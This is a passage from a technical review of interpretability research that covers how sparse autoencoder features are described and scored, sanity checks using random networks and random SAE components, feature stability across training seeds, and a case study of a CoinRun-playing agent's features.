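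A description that holds on every dataset still doesn't show that the model uses the direction, which Shi and colleagues treat as a separate causal question. Paulo and colleagues compared how a language model's output changes when researchers alter the activations of SAE features and of random features. The effects of SAE features became easier to explain in later layers, while those of random features remained uninterpretable.

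## Sparse autoencoder features described from their strongest examples

The largest SAEs have millions of features, so researchers have language models write most of the descriptions. They first used this method on neurons. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. They ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 excerpts and showed GPT-4 the 20 that activated each neuron most, as Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability*. These top excerpts led to better descriptions than random ones did.

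Even so, most of the descriptions were poor. According to OpenAI's summary, a little over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, where 1 is perfect, and most of those neurons were not very interesting. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* later checked the best-scoring 0.6% of the descriptions. Of the inputs that fit one of these descriptions, only 64% activated the neuron it described.

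SAE features are easier to describe than neurons. Paulo and colleagues report a median score of 74% for descriptions of features in Gemma 2 9B, compared with 59% for descriptions of the same model's neurons, on a test where guessing gives 50%.

### From a corpus to a description

Paulo and colleagues first run the language model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of text and store the feature activations. The choice of text limits which features they can describe. In an SAE with 131,000 features, about 15% never activated on this text, compared with 1% on the Pile, which is closer to the SAE's training data.

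Next, the program picks 40 excerpts for each feature, each 32 tokens long. It marks the tokens on which the feature is active, lists their activations, and asks Llama 3.1 70B for a short description of the pattern. In one of the prompt's worked examples, the marked phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and the description is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment". Describing a million features this way costs about $200.

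Finally, a language model uses the description to make predictions about other excerpts, and the program compares these with the feature's real activations.

### Predicting activations on new text

This last step is also the test of a policy summary: can a reader predict what the examples didn't show?

Bills and colleagues introduced simulation scoring, the kind of test that Cunningham and colleagues later used on random directions. A language model uses a feature's description to predict its activation on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Suppose a feature activates on the word "stop", but only after words like "don't" and "can't". On "Don't stop at the bus stop", its activations might be 0, 8, 0, 0, 0, 0. Given only the description "the word 'stop'", a model might predict 0, 8, 0, 0, 0, 8, for a correlation of 0.63.

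Paulo and colleagues introduced detection scoring, which asks only whether the feature is active anywhere in an excerpt. The language model sees five excerpts at a time and answers yes or no for each. Here are the answers it might give for the same feature with two different descriptions:

| Excerpt | Feature active | "The word 'stop'" | "'Stop' after 'don't'" |
|---|---|---|---|
| We can't stop now | Yes | Yes | No |
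| Please don't stop | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| She waited at the bus stop | No | Yes | No |
| The recipe needs two eggs | No | No | No |
| It rained all night | No | No | No |
| Correct answers | | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

Both descriptions score 80%, but the first is too broad and the second too narrow. Precision, as defined earlier, is the share of active excerpts that fit the description. It is 100% for the broad description (two of two) and 50% for the narrow one (one of two). Sensitivity is the share of fitting excerpts that are active. It is 67% for the broad description (two of three) and 100% for the narrow one (one of one).

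Detection is much cheaper than simulation. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features with Llama 70B and 100 excerpts per feature costs about $590 by detection and $18,700 by simulating one token at a time. Researchers can therefore afford to test weak activations as well as strong ones. But detection doesn't check whether a description identifies the right word in an excerpt. For this, Paulo and colleagues use a third test, fuzzing, which marks some words in each excerpt and checks whether they fit the description.

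The scores can differ widely. One feature's description, about web addresses that contain a query, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. A language model could easily tell that a marked web address fitted the description, but not which parts of the address would activate the feature.

All these tests also depend on how a language model interprets the description. A worked example in the detection prompt describes a feature as words for American football positions, "specifically the tight end position". In the answer given as correct, an excerpt about a tackle and a guard matches this description, but one about a defensive end does not. A careful human reader could easily have answered differently.

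### Why the top of the range misleads

A description can fit a feature's strongest examples and fail on most of the others. Suppose a feature is active on 10,000 tokens in a corpus, and someone checks all of them against its description:

| Activation | Tokens | Mean activation | Tokens that fit | Share that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 200 | 10 | 180 | 90% |
| Weak | 9,800 | 1 | 980 | 10% |
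| All | 10,000 | 1.18 | 1,160 | 11.6% |

The top 20 examples all come from the strong group, so about 18 of them will fit the description, and it will look excellent. But the description fits only 11.6% of the tokens on which the feature is active. Weighting each token by its activation raises the share to 23.6% (2,780 of a total activation of 11,800), still far below the 90% among the top examples.

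Real features show the same trend, though not necessarily so sharply. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations of each of four features in Claude 3 Sonnet. The strongest activations all fitted the descriptions well, but the fit got worse as activations weakened. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for instance, was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. Activation strength may represent the model's confidence that a concept is present, or how central an example is to the concept. The SAE may also have separated the concepts imperfectly, or the description may be slightly wrong.

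Templeton and colleagues don't expect very weak activations to mean much. They found that rounding small activations down to zero could make features more specific without making the SAE's reconstruction much worse. The TopK SAEs in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) have a similar step built in, which keeps only the k largest feature activations for each token and sets the rest to zero. Simple descriptions based on word patterns captured over 1.5 times as large a share of activations for TopK features as for ordinary SAE features, with only a small increase in false matches.

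The opposite view is that weak activations matter because later layers use them. A later neuron might respond to the sum of several features, so three weak activations could affect it as much as one strong one. Someone who understood only each feature's strongest activations would not understand what the neuron was responding to. In the example above, the weakly activating tokens also account for 83% of the feature's total activation.

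The disagreement is largely about how quickly a feature's effect grows with its activation. If the effect is proportional to the activation, 23.6% is a reasonable measure of how much the description covers. But leaving a feature out of the SAE's reconstruction adds an error that grows roughly with the square of the activation. If we weight by the square, and treat every strong activation as exactly 10 and every weak one as 1, the measure becomes 64%.

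Researchers can test a description directly by replacing a feature's real activations with the ones predicted from the description and measuring how much the language model's output changes. Bills and colleagues proposed this test for neurons, but they mostly used correlations between predicted and real activations because the test took a lot of compute.

For some purposes, the answer doesn't matter much. An alarm for the concept in the example could be set to go off only when the activation is above 5, and about 90% of its alarms would be correct. If it went off at any activation, about 88% of its alarms would be false.

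### Examples from across the range

If the strongest examples mislead, an obvious remedy is to show the language model some weaker ones. Paulo and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the excerpts, using more than 500 features. They tested each description on 100 excerpts that didn't activate the feature and 100 that did, with ten from each tenth of the activation distribution. The table shows median scores:

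| Excerpts used to write the description | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|
| Highest activations | 72% | 73% |
| Random choice from all activations | 74% | 76% |
| Equal numbers from each part of the range | 74% | 77% |
| None (a random description) | 51% | 51% |

Using the whole range helped by only two to four percentage points, about as much as showing 40 excerpts instead of ten. On a third score, which measures how similar a description is in meaning to the excerpts, descriptions written from the top examples did slightly better.

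The gain also depends on what the test includes. Descriptions based on the top examples made it easier to rule out text that didn't activate the feature but harder to recognise weak activations, a weakness that wouldn't have shown up in a test using only strong activations. EleutherAI, the research group behind this pipeline, had found the same pattern in an earlier experiment with GPT-2. It also found that weak activations were harder to predict in general, which fits the view that some of them are noise.

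The difference is small on average but large for some features. For one feature, the description based on the top excerpts was about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. The wider sample also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, so the feature seems to respond partly to spelling. The description based on the wider sample scored 93% on detection, compared with 74% for the one based on the top excerpts.

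For another feature, the top examples were clearly about food, often leftovers, and the description based on them scored 89%. With the wider sample, the language model missed this pattern and wrote something vague about prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity. That description scored 54%, hardly better than a random one.

Neither way of choosing excerpts is therefore reliable for every feature, just as no single type of clip worked for every Frogger agent. Since descriptions are easy to produce, it would be sensible to write one from each sample and keep the one that better predicts the feature's activations on new text.

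### Near misses and attempts to refute a description

The choice of inactive excerpts also matters. Most features are active in less than 0.1% of the text, so random inactive excerpts are usually about something completely different. In the detection example above, the broad description failed only on the excerpt about the bus stop. It would have scored 100% if the program had drawn another random sentence instead. Gao and colleagues warn that this problem gets worse as SAEs grow and their features become more specific.

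One remedy is to use near misses, excerpts that resemble the active ones but don't activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues suggest taking them from features with similar directions. They cite earlier work in which many descriptions didn't distinguish a feature from similar ones.

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, instead look for inactive sentences that are similar to the active ones. These sentences showed that existing methods are biased towards descriptions that are too broad and that overlook that a feature can have several meanings. Ma and colleagues therefore build descriptions from separate components, so a feature like the one above could have one component for protective buffers and another for Buffy. A program then refines the description step by step, exploring alternatives as branches of a tree. Both changes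 improved the descriptions.

OpenAI found in 2023 that GPT-4's descriptions of neurons improved when it generated possible counterexamples and revised the descriptions based on how the neurons responded. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) extends this into a longer investigation. A language model proposes several explanations of a feature, designs experiments to test them, and revises them using the results. This method can use evidence that the original examples didn't contain, unlike a description written once from a fixed list.

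Near misses are especially useful when a feature seems to represent something abstract. Researchers might look for "reasoning" features by comparing text that contains reasoning with text that doesn't, but certain words also tend to appear alongside reasoning. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified mathematical argument that SAEs may favour such words because they vary less than the reasoning around them.

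One proposed test is to insert the suspected cue words into other text and see whether they are enough to activate the feature. A language model also searches for counterexamples. The image unit that might detect feathers, beaks or sky posed the same difficulty.

### How far to trust a single score

A feature's score can also change for reasons that have little to do with the feature. van der Ben and colleagues scored about 250 features in each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, while changing one part of the process at a time. They then calculated how much of the variation in scores came from stable differences between features. A value of 1 means that each feature kept the same score, while a value near 0 means that a feature's score in one run gave no indication of its score in the next. Each cell gives the result for Pythia first:

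| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |
| Model that wrote the description | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Random draw of active excerpts | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |

Simulation and detection scores hardly depended on the wording, but they changed a great deal when the program drew different excerpts from the same corpus. The ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as two random selections would.

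Fuzzing scores changed even when only the wording changed. This is surprising because fuzzing agreed with human ratings better than detection or simulation did in the study by Paulo and colleagues.

Some of the variation between corpora may be real, since a feature can respond differently to computer code and to encyclopedia articles, as the BERT neuron did to novels and Quora questions. However, the scores also disagreed between two collections of general text. Each corpus sample had only 320,000 tokens, compared with the 10 million that Paulo and colleagues used. Many features may have had few active excerpts, so larger samples might give steadier scores.

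Average scores were much more stable. Pythia's mean detection score was between 0.66 and 0.69 on all four corpora. These scores are therefore reasonable for describing a large group of features, but risky for picking out the ten most interpretable ones. Comparing SAEs across papers is also risky, because differences in the scoring process had a larger effect than differences between types of SAE.

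### Descriptions from a feature's weights

Some features, like the reputation feature mentioned earlier, are easier to describe by their effects than by their strongest examples. EleutherAI found one that was active on a mixture of function words and punctuation marks. A language model could not explain these examples well, but the feature's weights showed that it made words like "her", "she" and "herself" more likely to come next.

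In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) build a whole method on weights, with no corpus and no language model to write descriptions. They calculate two scores for every token t in the vocabulary:

input score = e · E(t)

output score = d · U(t)

Here e is the list of weights that the SAE's encoder uses to compute the feature's activation, and d is the feature's direction in the decoder. E(t) is the list of numbers that represents t when it enters the language model, and U(t) is the list the model uses to compute how likely t is to come next. Apart from some rescaling, each score is the sum of the products of matching numbers. A high input score means the token tends to activate the feature, and a high output score means the feature makes the token more likely. For one feature in Gemma 2 9B, the ten tokens with the highest output scores include "freezer", "refrigeration",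 "ice" and "chilled".

Such a list is useful only if the tokens belong together. Liu and Deng check whether the top ten are similar in spelling and in the model's representation, and whether the feature's effect is concentrated on a few tokens. Using output scores, about 24% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B pass all three tests. These figures depend on the thresholds, which Liu and Deng set at the median of one layer, but a language model's judgments of the lists, made without access to the test results, mostly matched those results.

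The pass rate also varies with depth. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no features in the first layers pass by output scores, but over half do in the last layer. The pattern is roughly reversed for input scores, so early features seem to detect tokens and late ones to predict them. Neither score accounts for the layers between the feature and the model's input or output, which may be one reason many features in the middle layers of the Gemma models fail.

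To check that the lists reflect real effects, Liu and Deng set 100 passing features per layer to zero and measured the change in the model's score for each feature's top token. For each one, they did the same with a comparable feature that had failed the tests. The passing feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer, and the typical difference was large. This is strong causal evidence, which descriptions based on examples usually lack. But Liu and Deng made these changes on the text that activated each feature most, so the result doesn't show whether weak activations matter.

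Most features did not pass, so this method does not describe them in terms of tokens. Some may have other effects, such as changing which earlier words the model attends to. Researchers can also find these effects in the weights, but they are harder to express as a short label.

### Models trained to put activations into words

Another approach is to train a language model to describe a feature's direction without giving it any examples. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) add the direction to the activations of a Gemma 3 model while it processes a fixed prompt asking for an explanation. They train the layers after the one where the direction is added to produce the feature's existing description, then test the model on features that weren't used in training. Another language model judges whether each new description agrees with the existing one.

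The table shows how often they agreed for 1,000 features with especially clear descriptions, after training on 12,000 others:

| Size of the Gemma 3 model | Early layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 15% | 4% |
| 4 billion parameters | 35% | 10% |
| 27 billion parameters | 49% | 20% |

Larger models are clearly better at this, but even the largest, trained on 48,000 descriptions, agreed with the existing description for only 56% of the early-layer features.

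Agreement is also an imperfect measure of accuracy. The descriptions used for training and testing came from Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues features, and were written by language models that inferred them from top-activating examples. The new model has learned to predict descriptions based on the strongest examples, so it probably misses what those examples leave out. When the two descriptions disagree, the new one could be better. Testing both on text from the whole activation range would help show which is more accurate.

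The method's main advantage is speed. Once trained, the model can describe features from a new SAE without processing a corpus, and with a small adapter it can describe features from a different language model.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) train models to answer questions about activations without an SAE. The training tasks include answering questions about a model's instructions, classifying text, and predicting the words before or after a passage, all from activations. In one test on models that would hint at a secret word but never say it, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals.

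The oracle wasn't trained on feature descriptions, so it doesn't depend on top-activating examples the way SAEVerbalizer does. Karvonen and colleagues tried adding them to the training, but the results were too mixed to justify the extra complexity.

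## Tests of whether convincing examples show a real and reliable feature

Most of the scores described so far measure how well a description predicts a feature's activations. A feature can score well and still be a poor guide to the model, because it may stay inactive on much of the text that fits its description, or it may reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model has learned.

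### Activation on new text like the examples

A feature's top examples leave out similar text that failed to activate it, just as one set in the Pong experiment left out a critical state. Tian and colleagues check for such text by measuring a feature's sensitivity, the share of new, similar texts that activate it. They run Gemma 2 2B on two million tokens and collect 15 excerpts that activate the feature, including the ten with the highest activations. GPT-4.1-mini then writes ten new texts of the same kind. If the excerpts all mention watermelon, for instance, it might write about a watermelon-eating competition at a birthday party.

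GPT-4.1-mini doesn't see a written description of the feature. In early trials, adding one made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, probably because some descriptions were too general.

The main test used an SAE with about a million features. Of the 2,061 features tested, 1,347 had a description score of at least 0.9. Among these, 82 (6%) were active on no more than half of their new texts, and 23 (2%) on no more than a fifth. Ten texts per feature is a small sample, but chance can't explain so many low results. If the texts were independent trials and every feature had a true sensitivity of 90%, a feature would be active on half or fewer of its texts about once in 600 tests. That would give about two such features among the 1,347, rather than 82. Tian and colleagues conclude that many interpretable features have poor sensitivity, though most did well.

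Low scores could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini wrote poor imitations. To check this, annotators compared texts with a feature's examples without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of real activating excerpts. A feature might still follow a narrower rule that the annotators didn't notice, but then the examples would also have given them the wrong idea of when it activates.

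One known cause of poor sensitivity is "feature absorption". SAE training favours having few features active at once, so a feature for mathematics may stay inactive on text about algebra if the SAE also has an algebra feature.

Larger SAEs have more of these specific features, so absorption might lower their sensitivity. Tian and colleagues found lower sensitivity in larger SAEs, though they didn't test the cause. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. In a separate set of smaller SAEs, average sensitivity also fell with size for all seven types tested, including one designed to avoid the problems of large dictionaries.

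These averages include only features that activated at least 15 times in the two million tokens and stayed active on at least 90% of their excerpts after the researchers shortened them. These requirements excluded 51% of features in the 65,000-feature SAEs and 79% in the largest ones, so the results provide little evidence about rare features or those that depend on a long passage. The score also counts any activation as a success, however weak.

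### Finding the text that doesn't belong

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, also don't use descriptions. They consider a feature interpretable if people can distinguish text that activates it from text that doesn't, even if nobody can describe the difference.

In their main test, intruder detection, a person or language model sees five excerpts and must find the one that doesn't activate the feature. The program highlights the active tokens in the other four and random tokens in the intruder. The four activating excerpts come from the same tenth of the feature's activation range, so the researchers can compare strong activations with weak ones. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

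Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 105 features from SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. They were right 64% of the time overall and 78% for the strongest activations. Accuracy was above 80% for a third of the features and below 30% for one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on the same features correlated with theirs at 0.83, so a language model could probably run the test on a larger scale. But two interpretability researchers may not be typical of human readers.

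Accuracy was lower for weak activations but still better than guessing. For the most interpretable features, it stayed above 75% across the whole range. This is some evidence that weak activations are not just noise.

In another version, all five excerpts activated the feature, but one came from a different part of the activation range. If features were either on or off and had a single meaning, nobody could pick it out more than 20% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B found a weak example among four strong ones 51% of the time, but found a strong example among four weak ones only about 13% of the time. Weak examples may vary so much that the strong one doesn't stand out.

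Paulo and Belrose also tried a method that needs less computation because it doesn't use a large language model. A small model turns each excerpt into a list of numbers, and the method checks whether a new activating excerpt is closer to other activating excerpts than to inactive ones. The correlation between these scores and the human ones was 0.42 at first, and rose to 0.78 after Paulo and Belrose trained the small model for this kind of task.

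Intruder detection avoids errors introduced by a description, but unlike the sensitivity test, it doesn't measure how often a feature fails to activate on relevant text. The intruder is text that activates some other feature, so it is usually about something else. A watermelon feature that missed half of all mentions of watermelon could still get a perfect score, because the test never includes the missed mentions.

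### Features of networks that have learned nothing

A more basic check is to apply the same methods to a network that can't have learned any concepts. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with random weights. They either used the weights from before training or replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and spread. They did the replacement both on the whole model and on everything except the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens as they enter the model.

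They also needed a control that should fail, so they kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred. The model therefore received no consistent information about words.

Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features from each SAE, and the researchers scored the descriptions by fuzzing, which tests whether marked words fit a description. For Pythia-6.9B, the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored barely above chance. For the smallest models, though, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones.

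Random networks can do this well because their input is not random. Unlike in the control, each word has the same embedding every time it occurs, and the layers transform it by the same fixed rule. Suppose an input x is a sum of a few directions, and a layer multiplies it by a random matrix W:

x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂

Wx = f₁(Wd₁) + f₂(Wd₂)

The random layer changes the directions, but there are still only two, with the same activations f₁ and f₂. An SAE can therefore still find a direction for a particular word. Real layers are more complicated, and Heap and colleagues found some evidence that random networks can also strengthen such structure.

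A feature that activates on one word is easy to describe. The paper lists nine example features from random networks, and the top examples for each show it active on a single token, such as "papers", "trainers" or "small". Some of the descriptions sound broader than that. The one for "small" begins "Adjectives describing size", and the one for "Stark" is about people or entities with authority over something. A reader who saw only these descriptions might think the random network had learned grammar or social roles.

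Heap and colleagues could tell trained networks from random ones by measuring the entropy of each feature's activation, or how widely it was spread over different tokens. Entropy is 0 bits for a feature that activates only on "papers" and 2 bits for one that activates equally on four tokens. In trained networks, average entropy rose in later layers, as expected if features there were more abstract. In random networks, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way.

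High entropy alone doesn't show that a feature is abstract, since entropy was also high in the control, where features activated on many different tokens for no clear reason. Combining entropy with description score was more informative, because only the trained networks had features that activated on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

Leo Gao, the lead author of the work on TopK SAEs, defended SAEs by blaming the evaluation methods, and said he would bet that features from random networks were much worse than real ones. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter argued that single-token features explained the similar scores. The thread also quotes a 2023 Anthropic check of a one-layer model with random weights. Many of the features responded to single tokens such as "span" and "file", and the researchers couldn't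 make much sense of the rest.

The entropy results largely support this reply, and Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones. But accepting this reply means accepting that a high average score can come from features that merely detect words. Intruder detection would probably have the same problem, because it is easy to spot the excerpt in which "papers" isn't highlighted.

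Other ways of looking for features may be less vulnerable. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searches for meaning in the individual positions of a model's activations, without an SAE. It found no coherent features in random versions of three language models.

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and made parts of the SAE random instead. They compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines:

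- In the frozen decoder, the features' directions keep their random starting values, while the encoder learns as usual.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move a little but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)
- In the frozen encoder, the weights that determine what activates each feature stay random. The SAE learns only the activation threshold and the directions.

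The main result is that the baselines nearly match fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. The interpretability score comes from a version of the detection test.

Sparse probing picks the one feature that best separates two kinds of text, such as positive and negative reviews, and measures how well a classifier can tell them apart using that feature alone. Causal editing tries to change one fact without changing others. For example, researchers might replace some of the feature activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" to see whether the language model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

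The headline scores come from different baselines, however. These are the full results for one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three runs:

| Test | Fully trained | Frozen decoder | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (explained variance) | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

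The frozen decoder comes close to the trained SAE on sparse probing but does much worse on causal editing. The soft-frozen decoder matches the trained SAE on causal editing and nearly matches it on interpretability, but does worse on sparse probing. No single baseline matches the trained SAE on everything. Across two language models and two types of SAE, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

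The gaps are still small, given that the comparison is with partly random SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested one SAE repeatedly with different random seeds to measure how much its scores varied. He estimates that two single scores must differ by at least 0.035 on sparse probing, or 0.016 on a similar interpretability test, for the difference to exceed noise. By that standard, a gap of 0.03 is within the noise for sparse probing but not for interpretability. The gap of 0.01 on causal editing is much smaller than the variation between Korznikov and colleagues' runs.

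Sparse probing may also be too easy to pass. The SAEs for Gemma 2 2B had 73,728 features, and Korznikov and colleagues point out that with so many to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

The interpretability result is less surprising given that a feature's top examples depend on its encoder, and the baseline that scored 0.87 has an encoder that learns freely. When the encoder was random, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. The comparison therefore shows that clear examples are weak evidence about a feature's direction, not that random activation patterns look as meaningful as learned ones. This matters to anyone who wants to change the model's behaviour by adding or removing that direction.

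The soft-frozen decoder is also not entirely random, because each direction can turn by up to 37 degrees. In the 2,304-dimensional space of Gemma 2 2B's activations, that is enough to reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with almost any chosen direction, while two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The features could therefore capture a good deal about the model. Requiring a similarity of at least 0.95 with the starting direction reduced the scores only to 0.64 on sparse probing and 0.68 on causal editing, but this stricter limit still allows a similarity of about 0.3 with almost any chosen direction.

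An experiment on artificial data gives more direct evidence that SAEs can miss the true features. Korznikov and colleagues created activations from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others, and trained four types of SAE on these activations. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. In real networks nobody knows the true directions, so a researcher would see that the reconstruction was good but not that features were missing.

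Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a rejection of SAEs. They recommend testing every new type of SAE against the same baselines.

### Features that come back when training is repeated

If SAEs mostly used their random starting directions, SAEs with different starting points would learn different features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the random seed. They counted a feature as reappearing if another SAE had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, which would practically never happen with random directions.

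So SAEs can learn much more than their starting points, at least for this model and type of SAE, but they may need long training. Korznikov and colleagues found that most directions were still close to their starting values after 5% to 10% of training, when reconstruction was already good. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu studied SAEs on a small network trained to do arithmetic. Reconstruction stopped improving after about 20 passes through the data, but the features of different SAEs kept becoming more alike for over 1,000 passes.

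Gerasimov and colleagues also compared stable features, which reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, with unstable ones, which reappeared in at most 5%. Removing the stable features harmed reconstruction and the language model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Descriptions of unstable features were more often about spelling or punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% for stable features. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable from their descriptions alone with 88% accuracy.

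Checking whether a feature reappears is useful because the result doesn't depend on anyone finding the examples convincing. But a feature for a single word could also pass this check. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) also warns that stability scores depend on which sources of randomness researchers vary.

Another result suggests that more specific tests can separate trained SAEs from random ones. *SAE-Audit* (2026) looked for single features that matched named attributes of clinical trials, choosing each feature on half of the trials and testing it on the other half. The average F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, was about 0.40 for SAE features and 0.22 for random directions. But when the researchers used the features to predict whether a trial would be completed, the SAE was only 1.8 percentage points more accurate, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

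Peng, Movva and colleagues defend SAEs more broadly in *Position*. They accept that SAEs may be less effective when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change, and they argue that the negative results mostly concern such tasks. They think SAEs are especially good at finding concepts that nobody thought to look for.

This defence makes some of the problems above less serious. A feature that activates on only half of the relevant text can still point researchers to something unexpected, which they can then study by other means. But they can't use the feature to rule anything out.

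## The CoinRun agent studied through both its features and its behaviour

Researchers usually study an agent's behaviour and a network's features in different systems, which makes the results hard to compare. An agent that plays the video game CoinRun has been studied in both ways. In 2020, one team found a feature inside its network that appeared to detect the coin the agent was supposed to collect. A year later, another team tested the agent in altered levels and found that it ran past the coin when the coin was no longer in its usual place.

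### The game and the network

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin at the right end, where there is also a wall. On the way it must avoid buzzsaws, moving enemies and lava. Touching the coin ends the level and gives the only reward. A program generates each level at random, so the agent can't succeed by memorising a route, but the coin is always at the right end.

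A team led by Jacob Hilton trained a convolutional network on CoinRun for about two billion steps, after which it failed only about one level in 200. The network takes a single 64 × 64 pixel image as input and has no memory. Two small squares in the corner of the image show how fast the agent is moving.

The network outputs a policy, which gives a probability for each action, and a value function, which estimates the future reward from the current state. Since the coin is the only reward, the value function roughly estimates the chance that the agent will finish the level.

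HIGHLIGHTS, the method used for Pac-Man, would not work directly here because the network doesn't compute Q-values. Hilton's team instead looked for revealing moments by scoring how much better or worse an action turned out than the value function had predicted. This led them to two moments when the network misread the screen. In one, the estimated chance of success jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because a yellow-brown shape in the background looked like a coin next to a wall. In the other, the estimate fell from 94% to 85% because the agent's own body looked like a buzzsaw. Both errors were too brief to affect what the agent did.

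### Features from a few thousand observations

To find features, Hilton's team recorded a few thousand images from the agent's games and ran them through the network. They concentrated on the third of its five convolutional layers, because the others were much harder to interpret. This layer has 32 channels. The researchers put the activations in a table A, with a row for each position in each image and a column for each channel, and approximated it as the product of two smaller tables:

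A ≈ WH

Each row of H is a direction (a weighted combination of channels), and W shows how active each direction is at each position. This method, non-negative matrix factorisation, allows no negative numbers in W or H, so it can add directions but not subtract them. It resembles an SAE, but it reduced the 32 channels to 16 directions, whereas an SAE usually has many more features than the layer has neurons.

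The program found the places where each direction was most active and displayed the surrounding patches of the screen. It limited how many patches could come from the same position, to make the examples more varied. The researchers then labelled the directions by hand. Some labels were simple, such as "Coin", while others show that the patches were ambiguous, such as "Left end of platform or bottom/right of screen?".

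Most of the directions were close to single channels. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports something similar for an agent that solves box-pushing puzzles. Every interpretable SAE feature the researchers found was already present in a single channel. For features related to the agent's moves, the channels' F1 scores were on average 5.9% higher than those of the SAE features. In small networks like these, an extra tool for finding features may not add much.

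When Hilton's team searched for the strongest activations separately at each position on the screen, they found that the coin feature was also strongly active on one of the speed squares when the agent was running right at full speed. The feature's label did not cover this, and a reader who had seen only patches with coins would not have known it.

Generating images by gradient ascent, as researchers do for image classifiers, produced only clouds of colour. Hilton's team tried shifting the image by different amounts, penalising extreme colours and retraining the agent with randomly generated artwork, but none of these helped. They think this is because CoinRun requires little visual ability. The network can recognise a buzzsaw from a few pixels in a certain arrangement, which works on real game screens but has unpredictable effects on the much wider range of images that gradient ascent explores.

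### Which features affect the value function

The top patches show what activates a feature, but not whether the rest of the network uses it. Hilton's team therefore estimated how much each activation contributed to the value function. If a is the list of activations in the layer and F(a) is the resulting value estimate, the contribution of activation i is

aᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂aᵢ(αa) dα

The program scales all the activations up together from zero to their real values, averages the estimate's sensitivity to activation i along the way, and multiplies that average by activation i's real value. The contributions add up to F(a) − F(0), the whole change in the estimate. Contributions from coins were usually positive, and those from enemies and buzzsaws were usually negative.

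There were exceptions, which Hilton's team thought could arise because some things nearly always appear together. They give an example in which the value estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. Since a coin and a long wall both appear there, the network could add 1 point for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. It could equally ignore the coin and add 2 for the wall:

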